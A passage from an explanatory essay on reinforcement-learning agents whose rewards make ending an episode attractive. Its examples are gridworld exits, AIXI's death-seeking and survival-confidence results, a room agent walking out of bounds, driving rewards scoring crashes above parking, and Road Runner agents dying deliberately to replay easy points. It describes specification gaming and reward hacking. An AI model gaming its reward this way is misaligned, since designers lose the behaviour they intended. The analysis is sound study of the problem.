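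*Making Complex Decisions*, a notebook in the textbook's aimacode repository, solves the grid for several living rewards and gives a different explanation for why the agent heads for the nearest exit at r = −4. It attributes this to the living reward being lower than the reward of the worse exit, which suggests a threshold of −1. But without slipping, an agent at the start should still choose the good exit at r = −1.5, since it returns −6.5 and the bad exit returns −7. From (4,1), the bad exit is already better at r = −0.7, which is well above −1, because it returns −1.7 and the good exit returns −1.8. The choice depends on the total penalty for the extra moves to the good exit, so comparing one step's penalty with one exit's reward isn't enough.

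### What slipping changes

Slipping affects both parts of the formula. An agent heading for the good exit may fall into the bad one, and an agent heading for the bad exit may slip away from it and finish at the good one. Routes also take longer than their length in cells. Suppose heading for the bad exit takes n₁ moves on average and ends at the good exit with probability p₁, while heading for the good exit takes n₂ moves and ends there with probability p₂. The agent should head for the bad exit when

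r < −2(p₂ − p₁)/(n₂ − n₁).

Without slipping, p₂ is 1 and p₁ is 0, which gives the earlier formula. With slipping, an agent in (4,1) that heads for the good exit takes 4.5 moves on average and reaches it 77% of the time. If it heads for the bad exit, it takes 1.5 moves on average and ends up at the good one 9% of the time. The gap in moves is still almost exactly 3, but the gap in probability drops from 1 to 0.68, so the threshold rises from −0.67 to −0.45. A milder penalty is now enough to make the bad exit the better choice, because the good exit is less certain.

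| Cell | Moves to bad exit | Moves to good exit | Threshold without slipping | Threshold with slipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the start | 4 | 5 | −2 | −1.56 |
| (3,2), beside the bad exit | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1.65 |
| (4,1), under the bad exit | 1 | 4 | −0.67 | −0.45 |

The last column comes from solving the third edition's rules exactly, and two of its four boundaries differ slightly from those printed in the book. The calculation gives −0.453 where the book has −0.4278, and −1.650 where the book has −1.6284. The other two, −0.0850 and −0.0221, match.

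One difference between editions can be ruled out as the cause. Hahsler's *MDP*, a worked version of the grid, quotes a caption from another edition that attaches the rewards to moves instead of cells. The move into an exit then earns only the exit's reward, so the agent incurs one fewer step penalty whichever exit it uses. This raises the value of every open cell by 0.04, including the start, which goes from 0.705 to 0.745, but the optimal policy stays the same.

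The extra precision settles a disagreement about (3,2). In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) shows an agent in that cell heading for the good exit when r is below −1.6284, and explains that this exit is better on average although further away. In the notebook's run at −4, the agent goes to the bad exit instead. Gao's policy is correct only between about −1.65 and −1.56, where an agent in (3,1) heads for the bad exit but an agent in (3,2) does not. Below −1.65, an agent in (3,2) should also take the bad exit, as it does in the notebook. At −4, the bad exit gives that agent about −6.3 and the good exit about −8.6.

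Discounting also moves the thresholds slightly. Without slipping, the agent prefers the bad exit when r is below −(1 − γ)(1 + γᵏ)/(1 − γᵏ), where k is d₂ − d₁. At γ = 0.9, this threshold is −1.9 from the start and −0.64 from (4,1). Discounting has a larger effect when r is positive. Staying forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so the agent avoids both exits only when r is above 1 − γ, which is 0.1 here. For smaller positive values of r, it takes the good exit.

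The notebook uses γ = 0.9, and its output shows how easily the choice of discount factor can go unnoticed. At r = −0.04, the commentary repeats the book's remark that an agent in (3,1) takes the long way round, but the printed policy sends the agent up through the shortcut. Discounting makes a later reward worth less, in addition to the living penalty for each extra step, and that is enough to reverse a decision this close.

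### Why more training would not help

The agent that takes the bad exit is acting optimally under its rewards. Value iteration compares all the alternatives, including the good exit, and at r = −4 the bad exit gives the higher expected return from most of the cells near it. A learning agent that explored the whole grid thoroughly would settle on the same policy, so more exploration would only reinforce the choice. It could have helped Jueng's agents, which fell into a pit because they hadn't found the better goal.

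The same move can be a serious error under one living reward and optimal under another. Hahsler tried a hand-written policy that goes up to the top row and then right. From (4,1) this leads straight into the bad exit, and at r = −0.04 it returned −0.87 on average over 1,000 simulated episodes. The optimal policy has a value of 0.43 from there. At r = −0.5, with the same grid and exits, going up from (4,1) is optimal.

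A designer might easily miss this. Suppose r is −0.5 and every test starts from (1,1). The optimal policy goes up and around the wall, and the agent reaches (4,1) only after two unlucky slips, which happens in one episode out of 81. In the other 80 the agent always heads for the good exit, and its occasional accidental slips into the bad exit would make a deliberate move there harder to spot. Testing from every cell, or printing the whole policy as the notebook does, would reveal the problem.

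Whether this is specification gaming depends on what the living reward represents. If it is a penalty that accurately reflects the fuel each step burns, leaving by the bad exit is the right decision. The textbook presents it this way, as a lesson in balancing risk and reward. If the designer added the penalty only to make the agent hurry to the good exit, the same policy defeats the penalty's purpose. The reward function is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell which one applies by looking at it alone.

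### Death for an agent that considers every environment

In the grid, the designer chose the exits' rewards. Martin and colleagues studied how an idealised agent called AIXI behaves when nobody has assigned a reward to the ending. They showed that the ending then counts as zero, so the agent seeks it if the other rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives each a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept* (an observation and a reward). It then shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the percept well and chooses the next action with the highest expected return, using a weighted average over all the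 environments. No real computer could run AIXI, because it is uncomputable, but theorists use it as a model of what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output at some point, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities that such an environment assigns to the next percept may therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a distribution with this property a *semimeasure*. If an environment ν gives one possible percept a probability of 0.6, the only other one 0.3, and nothing else, the shortfall is 0.1. In general, after a history h and an action a, it is

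L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the probability of death at that step. AIXI's policy chooses an action from a history that ends in a percept. If no percept arrives, the policy has nothing to work from, and the agent never acts again.

Their proof that this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with reward 0 converts any environment whose percept probabilities sum to less than 1 into one where they sum to 1. It adds a percept for death, which gets the missing probability and a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it occurs. This adds only zeros to the expected return, so every policy keeps the same value. An agent therefore acts as though death were worth 0, even if it has no concept of death and its designer never assigned death a value.

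### Why the sign of the rewards matters

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from each turns a self-preserving agent suicidal, because the value of death stays at 0 while every other value falls. Suppose the discount weights add up to 1, and the agent can choose between a safe action that leads to an average reward of 0.5 from then on and an action that kills it at once. The subtraction lowers the safe action's value from 0.5 to −0.5 and leaves the fatal action's value at 0, so the agent switches to the fatal action.

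The result is closely related to the grid's threshold. If both exits were worth 0, the 2 in the formula would become 0 and so would the threshold, whatever the distances. The agent would then go to the nearest exit if the living reward were negative and stay inside if it were positive. Martin and colleagues note that a designer can avoid this dependence on the reward's sign by representing death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

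Their two theorems cover only an agent that already knows its environment and actions that lead to certain, immediate death. When death is likely but not certain, the agent's choice can change well before any reward becomes negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which one action is safe and always earns 1. Another earns 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1, which is better than the 2/3 from always taking the risk.

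Adding a constant c to both rewards makes the safe policy worth 1 + c and the risky one (2 + c)/3, so the risky policy is better whenever c is below −1/2. If the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4 instead of 1 and 2, the agent should take a 50% chance of death at every step, even though both rewards are positive. Keeping rewards positive therefore prevents an agent from choosing certain death, but it does not determine how much risk the agent will accept for a higher reward.

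### The agent that becomes sure it will survive

AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying from experience, and Martin and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. For any risky environment, they construct a safe counterpart by scaling up the percept probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. This counterpart produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent.

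Suppose an agent starts out giving equal weight to a risky environment, in which it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and to its safe counterpart. Each time the agent survives, it multiplies the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one by 0.9. After 10 steps the ratio is 0.35, and after 50 steps about 0.005. By then the agent puts its chance of dying on the next step at around 1 in 2,000, although the true chance is still 1 in 10.

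Nothing the agent observes can raise the ratio, because only its own death would be evidence for the risky environment, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, since the agent only ever sees histories in which it is still alive. As it survives more danger, it becomes more confident, wrongly, that it is safe. The researchers prove that the ratio never rises in any risky environment. For AIXI, they also prove that the estimated chance of death approaches zero over an endless history. Few agents in the example would get far towards that limit, since only about 1 in 200 survives the first 50 steps.

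The growing confidence applies only to the actions the agent takes. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent with positive rewards that expects the jump to be fatal never tries it. It would then receive the same percepts in the risky environment as in its safe counterpart, so it cannot learn from experience which one it is in. It becomes sure that it will live forever if it carries on as before, while still believing that a jump might kill it.

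Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment would seek death if its rewards were negative. They don't prove this for AIXI, which has to learn its environment. AIXI would first have to find out which actions are fatal, and each failed attempt would make it less inclined to believe that the action it had just tried was one of them.

### Limits of the idealisation

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. They argue that an agent that wants to end its own existence would do so once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. In the grid world, an agent with negative rewards takes the quickest exit it can find. An agent given negative rewards for safety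 might likewise end itself long before it became dangerous, having done little useful work.

They also caution that practical agents may behave differently from the ones in their proofs. One important difference is that training normally restarts an agent after each episode. A program learning to balance a pole goes through thousands of falls, and its estimates include all of them. This removes the cause of AIXI's false confidence, which is having only one life. Behavior still depends on the sign of the rewards, because the standard learning rules also give the state after an ending a value of 0.

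Interpreting the shortfall as death is open to question. *Value Under Ignorance*, which Hutter co-wrote nine years after the original paper, finds no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may have nothing more to predict, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. The paper explores a cautious approach in which the agent assumes the worst continuation still possible.

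If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the agent values everything as it would under the death interpretation. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so a shortfall is no longer attractive. Under this rule, adding a constant to every reward changes the value of all policies equally, so it no longer switches the agent from self-preservation to suicide. The cautious rule can still favour risky behaviour. In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation earns 1 per step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. The paper also concedes that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst.

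## Navigation and driving agents for which leaving or crashing scores better

The bad exit in the textbook grid carries a penalty of 1, but an exit in a navigation task may carry none. Irpan's (2018) essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* describes an agent that a coworker was training to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, and the agent learned to end its episodes that way. According to Irpan, "negative reward was plentiful" and positive reward was too hard to achieve, so a quick ending worth 0 was better than a long episode that risked losing points.

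Irpan says this story and the two he tells alongside it are secondhand and that he had seen no video of any of them, though none struck him as implausible. He gives no reward values, episode length or number of runs. This lack of detail is normal for such stories, which researchers seldom document formally and mostly pass around as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour. The story of the room agent is therefore weak evidence by itself, but later work has measured much the same behaviour.

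### A free exit and a goal out of reach

In Irpan's explanation, the agent left because leaving carried no penalty and because it could not yet reach the goal. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of each cause separately.

Suppose each step in the room gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives +10, and an exit with no penalty of its own lies three steps away. A practised agent reaches the goal in 20 steps and scores 8, while leaving scores −0.3, so the optimal policy is to go to the goal. A beginner wanders for 90 steps on average, which gives −9, and finds the goal on one attempt in ten, which adds an average of 1. Its attempts therefore score −8 on average, so it does much better by leaving.

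More generally, an attempt that incurs C in penalties and reaches the goal with probability q scores better on average than leaving when 10q − C is greater than −0.3. The beginner, with C = 9, would therefore have to succeed more than 87% of the time, while the practised agent, with C = 2, needs only more than 17%.

A learning agent estimates the return from continuing based on its own behaviour so far, not the best possible behaviour. Early in training, that behaviour earns very little, so leaving can look better than continuing even when the full task would earn far more. An agent that leaves every time, like Jueng's agents, never gathers the experience that would correct the estimate.

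Removing either cause changes the outcome. If leaving carried a penalty of 10, it would return −10.3, and the beginner would do better to keep searching. If the goal were easy to find, an exit without a penalty wouldn't matter. Without the numbers, we can't tell whether Irpan's phrase "too hard to achieve" means that the coworker's agent had no route to the goal worth taking, in which case leaving was optimal, or only that it had not found one.

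*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent playing a survival game in which it loses reward when its health falls and gains some when it recovers. The agent therefore loses reward if it dies of poor health, but walking into lava ends the episode without this loss. The agent ended 69.0% of the evaluation episodes by entering lava. Its estimates of future reward fell to near zero as episodes went on, and the paper calls states with a negative estimate "depressed states".

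With a penalty of 2 for death, the agent stopped doing this and succeeded significantly more often at the two hardest tasks, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. It had evidently been giving up achievements it could have earned, which suggests the second cause as well as the first. Entering lava may still have been the better choice under the original reward, since the health lost on the way to a diamond may have outweighed the reward for collecting it.

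### Irpan's view of local optima

Irpan includes the room story among cases that people call *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming. He takes the term to imply a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer had in mind. He thinks such solutions are the exception, and that the agent much more often settles into a poor local optimum because it has explored too little or too much.

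Irpan's example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for forward speed. In one run it learned to move along on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that using a burst of force to turn the fall into a backflip earned slightly more. From there, wriggling forward upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. The reward was correctly specified, since running would have earned more.

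By this definition, the room agent was reward hacking only if leaving earned more than any route to the goal. Irpan's explanation does not establish whether it did, so his anecdote may belong in the more common category. He bases his claim about which category is more common on his and his colleagues' experience, and gives no count.

Two studies from 2026 give the claim indirect support, because both made it easier for an agent early in training to gather useful experience without changing the reward. In *AGILE*, a paper on training tools for humanoid robots, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) used simulated forces to hold a robot upright early in training. The forces faded over the first 2,000 rounds of training. Across five random seeds, robots trained with these forces got past the initial phase of negative rewards faster and finished with a higher reward than robots trained without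 them.

*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) tests an alternative to the usual practice of sending a simulated wheeled robot back to a new start after every collision. The robot instead continues from where it hit something until it has used up a small budget of collisions, although the learning algorithm still treats each collision as the end of an episode. Robots with a budget of two reached their goals more often in both test environments, and the advantage was largest early in training. A collision was worth no more to the robot than under the usual practice, so the gain probably came from the extra experience.

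### A crash, a parked car and a finished trip

Self-driving research offers more systematic evidence about rewards, though not about behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the review relied mostly on correspondence with the researchers.

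Their test compares the returns of three imagined trips: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it completes the trip. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip certain to end in a crash, so a sound reward function should give staying parked a higher return than crashing.

The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, since a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of those seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the other nine publications, but their reading of those papers suggested a similar proportion.

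The reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. The car earns 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 for moving fully onto the sidewalk or into the other lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route driven at 60 km/h, crashing halfway scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. Staying parked scores 0, and completing the trip scores 1,003. Even a crash after 10 metres would score higher than staying parked. The damage penalty would have to exceed 501 for the halfway crash to score below staying parked.

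| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Isele and colleagues, left turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, city driving | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

Completing the trip has the highest return in all nine cases, so none of these rewards makes crashing the best policy for a car that can drive safely. The flaw matters for a car that can't yet drive safely and has to choose between a drive that will probably end in a crash and not driving at all. Seven of the nine rewards give the drive a higher return.

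### How much crash risk a reward tolerates

The two reward functions that passed this test still differ in how much risk they allow. To measure it, Knox and colleagues calculate the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the probability of completing the trip and every other attempt ends in a crash halfway, this *indifference point* satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(complete) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

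where G is the return of each trip.

The reward used by Isele and colleagues for turning at an intersection subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a turn of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so a completed turn returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash after 10 steps returns −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit takes 100 steps and returns −1.

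Solving −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, so attempting the turn scores better than waiting if fewer than about 16.5% of attempts end in a crash. At that rate, the car completes about five turns for every crash and drives only 0.11 km per collision.

The living penalty and the time limit account for much of this tolerance. Isele and colleagues used a limit of 60 seconds when other objects blocked the car's view. If a turn still took 4 seconds, the same calculation would give these figures:

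| Rule | Return for waiting | Highest crash rate at which driving is still better |
|---|---|---|
| No living penalty | 0 | 9.1% |
| 20-second limit | −1 | 16.5% |
| 60-second limit | −3 | 34.9% |
| 202-second limit | −10.1 | 100% |

If the time limit were longer than 202 seconds, a guaranteed crash would score better than waiting, and this reward would fail the first test too. This would happen even with the same collision penalty, because the total penalty for waiting grows with the length of the episode.

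These figures, like all the returns in the analysis, are undiscounted. Knox and colleagues regard that as the right way to score a task with a definite end, and treat discounting as an aid to learning. But a trained agent maximises the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, the value Isele and colleagues used, a penalty of 0.01 per step never adds up to more than 1 however long the car waits, so the car would never prefer a guaranteed crash with a penalty of about 10. The discount factor therefore keeps the long time limit from making a crash score better than waiting, probably without anyone having intended it.

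The strictest of the nine rewards comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Under this reward, staying parked scores better than driving once the car crashes more often than about once per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score better by driving. Under the seven rewards that failed the first test, driving scores better at any crash rate, because even a certain crash halfway scores better than staying parked.

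With a heavier penalty, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that not driving scores better, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but object to keeping the penalty small permanently, since a penalty that suits a beginner is far too small for a competent driver.

### Rewards on paper and cars in training

Knox and colleagues calculated returns from published formulas and assumed routes and speeds. They did not train any cars, so none of this shows that trained cars crashed on purpose. They also report finding no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour described in the driving literature.

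They suggest that the reason is trial-and-error reward design. Researchers behind eight of the publications told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably. A designer who saw cars heading for the nearest wall would have changed the weights before publishing. The remaining flaws did not show up under the test conditions, but a different learning algorithm or a longer training run might still expose them.

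Most of the seven failures also differ from the room agent's escape. In CARLA the car earns its 501 by driving, and the crash penalty is too small to cancel that. The car gains nothing by crashing, since it would lose the second half of the trip.

The reward used by Wang and colleagues gives the car an incentive to escape by crashing. With a target speed of 60 km/h, a parked car loses 16.67 per second for missing the target and 1 for covering no distance, and gains 7.5 for keeping clear of other vehicles, for a net loss of about 10.2 per second. The penalty for a collision is 50, which is less than the car loses in five seconds of standing still. A car stuck at the start would return −50 if it could crash at once, against −3,711 if it waited out the six-minute limit. This is the same incentive as the bad exit in the grid, with a much larger living penalty.

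The result depends on the target speed, which Knox and colleagues hold at 60 km/h although the agent's actions change it. If the agent could lower the target to 12 km/h and drive at that speed, it would incur no penalty for slowness and would collect almost 7.5 per second for five minutes. The trip would return about 2,341, over four times as much as the one-minute trip at 60 km/h. So the same formula produces termination bias in a car that can't reach its target speed and survival bias in one that can choose a low target.

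### Early endings in recent robots and vehicles

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal among pillars. On each step, the arm loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal, plus a fixed 0.05. The penalty for touching a pillar is 0.2, equal to the fixed penalty for four steps. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and without an extra reward term for keeping clear of obstacles, the share of training episodes ending in a collision rose to 100%. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one.

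The paper describes the collapse as a failure to learn. The collapse looks just like termination bias, and the penalty sizes make that a natural explanation, but the paper doesn't compare the return from colliding with the return from reaching the goal. So the arm may have found the best policy under that reward, or only one that was easy to find. The finding also comes from preliminary runs, which the paper mentions to justify a design choice but doesn't analyse.

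Zhao and colleagues treat the same collapse as a routine hazard of training humanoids. They advise that if the average episode length drops to almost zero, the agent has become "suicidal", because continuing to collect negative rewards is worse than falling over and starting again. A penalty for falling prevents this only if, in every state where the robot might fall, the penalty is worse than the expected return from continuing.

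That return changes as the robot learns. Suppose a beginner loses 0.2 per step and γ is 0.99, so that continuing is worth −20. A penalty of 10 for falling is too small, because the robot still scores better by falling. If it later earns 0.1 per step by standing steadily, continuing is worth +10, and it would avoid falling even without a penalty. The same reward can therefore favour falling at the start of training and standing at the end. But a robot that falls at once may never learn to stand.

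Zhao and colleagues trained a robot to get up off the floor, comparing a hand-tuned penalty with their own method, which accounts for the value of continuing. Over five seeds, their method led to fewer bad endings and more consistent results. They don't report how often the collapse occurred, so their warning rests on experience rather than a measured rate.

Some current reward functions look open to the same problem under the test that Knox and colleagues devised. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, gives +45 for reaching the goal and −6 for a collision, and has an idle penalty with a weight of 0.05 per step. Episodes last up to 1,500 steps, or 50 seconds. If the idle penalty applied at every step, a car that never moved would lose 75 over a full episode, and idling for more than four seconds would lose more than a collision. Other terms in the reward could change these totals.

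*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its drone a positive reward for some failures. The final reward is 2.0 for reaching the goal, 0.16 for leaving the permitted area, 0.08 for crashing, and -1.0 for running out of time after 40 seconds. Going by these final rewards alone, a drone that either reaches the goal or runs out of time would score better on average by leaving the area, unless it reaches the goal on more than 39% of its attempts. If its failed attempts end in crashes instead, the threshold is about 4%. A competent drone does best by reaching the goal in both cases, but a drone early in training that usually runs out of time would score better by leaving. As with the older driving rewards, this conclusion is calculated from the rewards and not based on observations of drones leaving.

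### When a crash costs more than its penalty

In tasks that reward progress at every step, ending the episode is already a punishment. *SkyDreamer* (2025) trained racing drones with rewards for moving towards and through gates, and ended the episode at a collision. Extra penalties hindered learning and added no benefit, because a drone that crashed already lost the reward it would have earned on the rest of the course.

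Treating a crash as the end of an episode can penalize it too heavily. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained one-tenth-scale cars to drive fast around a track. After a collision, a separate controller backed the car away from the wall, and driving resumed within a few seconds. Standard methods still treat the collision as the end of the episode and assign zero value to everything after it. The researchers call this lost value a "hidden collision penalty" because it appears nowhere in the reward function.

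Suppose the car earns 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, so that driving on is worth 50. If recovery takes 40 steps, or two seconds, the delay reduces that value to about 33.5, so the actual loss from the collision is about 16.5. The standard method treats the collision as an ending and deducts the full 50. The extra 33.5 is the hidden penalty, which grows as recovery gets faster and would reach 50 if the car could recover instantly.

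Honda and colleagues replaced the zero with the value of the state after recovery, discounted for the time lost. Cars trained this way drove faster than cars trained by the standard methods, in simulation and on a real track. The fastest line passes close to the walls, so an agent that overestimates how much reward it would lose by touching them stays too far away.

Legged robots can learn to avoid falling by standing still. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) rewards a robot for matching a commanded speed and penalises behaviour that leads to falls, which end the episode. On the hardest ground, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a robot trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle. This avoided a fall but gave the robot no practice at crossing.

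## Atari agents that lose a life on purpose

In many Atari games, play continues after a lost life, so dying is a minor setback, much like the crashes that delayed the ReBound racing cars by only a few seconds. Dying also moves the player, sometimes to a better position. Playfun sacrificed lives in Bubble Bobble to cross the screen quickly, and agents trained by reinforcement learning have done the same in Road Runner to earn points.

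### An easy level that never comes back

Road Runner is a 1989 game for the Atari 2600 console, based on the Warner Bros. cartoon. The player controls the Road Runner, which runs left along a desert road while Wile E. Coyote chases it. The player earns points by eating birdseed and by knocking out the Coyote (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, *Trial without Error*, 2017). According to the Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* documentation, the player starts with three lives and loses one if the Coyote catches or shoots the bird, a truck hits it, or it steps on a landmine or falls off a cliff.

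According to the level notes on TASVideos, a site for playthroughs that players plan frame by frame, level 1 is a tutorial in which a player who keeps running left never gets caught. Level 2 has pits and landmines to jump, sometimes one right after the other, and on level 3 the Coyote wears roller skates. After level 8 the levels repeat, except that a copy of level 5 replaces level 1. A player who finishes level 1 therefore never plays it again, and the only way to collect its points a second time is to die before finishing it.

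Saunders and colleagues report that Atari agents learn to lose a life on purpose. An agent that dies at a precise time on level 1 has to repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The timing presumably matters because an agent that dies too early misses points later in level 1, and one that waits too long moves on to level 2.

*Specification Gaming Examples* summarises the case differently: the agent kills itself at the end of level 1 "to avoid losing in level 2". As with the Tetris pause, this wording suggests that the agent is averse to losing, but the reward doesn't penalise losing. The agent dies because the replay earns more points, even though giving up a life brings the end of the game closer.

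Other games let a player stay in an easy part without dying. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists an agent for the Atari game Elevator Action that stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over. The Road Runner agent prefers easy points for the same reason, but it has to die to get back to them.

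### When a replay is worth a life

Whether an agent should lose a life on purpose depends on its skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent near the end of level 1 has two lives left, including the current one. If it dies, it waits 20 steps, replays 300 steps of level 1 at 10 points per step, and then takes its last life to level 2. If it stays alive, it takes both lives to level 2. Its skill determines how many points per step it earns there and how long each life lasts.

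| Skill on level 2 | Points per step | Steps per life | Total score, going on | Total score, dying first | Value at γ = 0.99, going on | Value at γ = 0.99, dying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 250 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 392 | 793 |
| Middling | 8 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 11,000 | 800 | 810 |
| High | 12 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 15,000 | 1,200 | 826 |

Dying exchanges one life on level 2 for one replay, which earns 3,000 points, so it raises the total score only if a life on level 2 earns less than that. The agent with low skill should therefore die, since it earns only 1,000 points from a life on level 2, while the agent with high skill should go on.

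For an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the replay is worth 951, or 778 after the 20-step wait. Dying is still worth more to the middling agent, by 810 to 800, although it lowers the final score by 5,000 points. The lost life would have mattered about 1,000 steps later, and discounting reduces rewards that far away to almost nothing.

If lives on level 2 last 1,000 steps, dying raises the agent's total score only while it earns less than 3 points per step there, but dying raises its discounted return until it earns about 8.1. Between those two figures, an agent that perfectly maximises its discounted return keeps dying even though this lowers its total score. Saunders and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for Road Runner, so discounting may have helped to keep their agents on level 1, though they didn't test other values.

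The number of lives limits the exploit. On the last life, dying ends the game and earns nothing, so an agent with three lives can replay level 1 at most twice. Extra lives would raise this limit. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki and not a strong source, the game awards them at score thresholds that vary between versions. If an extra life requires T points and a replay earns R, each replay earns back R/T of a life on average, and n spare lives allow n/(1 − R/T) replays. With R = 3,000 and T = 10,000, two spare lives would allow about 2.9 replays. If a replay earned T points, the agent could stay on level 1 indefinitely.

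The example doesn't mention that, according to the same wiki, losing a life resets the value of birdseed to its base level in versions other than the arcade original. A replay in those versions would therefore earn fewer points than the first run.

An agent also has to detect when it is on its last life. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent received the screen cropped and shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels, so it may not have been able to do so.

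### A local optimum or the best score available

Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in. The example supports this, since an unskilled agent does better by replaying level 1 than by going on, but would do best by learning to play level 2 well. By dying, the agent also misses the practice it needs to learn level 2, much as legged robots that stopped in front of stepping stones never learned to cross them. In a footnote, they add that Road Runner does give agents an incentive to avoid these deaths, but that their agents didn't become good enough to learn this.

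Saunders and colleagues cite Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, for the claim that agents are known to find the exploit. That paper is about rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. An appendix sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore and lists Road Runner among eight games in which simple random exploration finds a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. The appendix doesn't mention dying, so the description of the deaths comes from Saunders and colleagues.

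The two papers also disagree about how good the exploit is. Bellemare and colleagues call the behaviour that score exploits lead to "optimal from an ALE perspective". ALE, the Arcade Learning Environment, is the software most researchers use to run Atari games, and it counts only points.

For Road Runner this could be true if each replay earned a full extra life and later levels paid less per step. Otherwise the lives run out, while a player who survives keeps collecting points. The playthrough on TASVideos clears 16 levels, so a good enough player can certainly get past level 2. Bellemare and colleagues call their classification rough, and "local optimum" probably describes this case better.

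Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) report in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that agents typically learn superhuman policies in Road Runner through a score exploit that differs greatly from human play, but they don't say what the exploit is. They compared a standard learning agent with one that also trained on recordings of a person playing. Each agent's score is an average over four runs, taken from its best stretch of three million steps.

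| Player | Road Runner score |
|---|---|
| Person, worst of five games | 8,400 |
| Person, best of five games | 20,200 |
| Agent that only imitates the person | 8,795 |
| Agent with recordings and rewards | 50,200 |
| Agent with rewards only | 51,688 |

The agent with the recordings scored higher than the other agent for the first 36 million steps, and the two scored equally after that. It kept the recordings in its memory throughout training, so examples of ordinary play evidently didn't limit its score to a human level.

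"Superhuman" is a weak claim here because the human player seems to have been inexperienced. The five games totaled 5,574 recorded steps, or about 1,115 each. If each step covered four frames, as it did for the agents, an average game lasted about 74 seconds. The TASVideos playthrough takes 13.5 minutes for 16 levels, or about 51 seconds per level, so the person was probably losing all three lives by around level 2. A score of 50,000 is far better than that, but it doesn't show that replaying level 1 beats skilled human play.

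### Treating a lost life as the end

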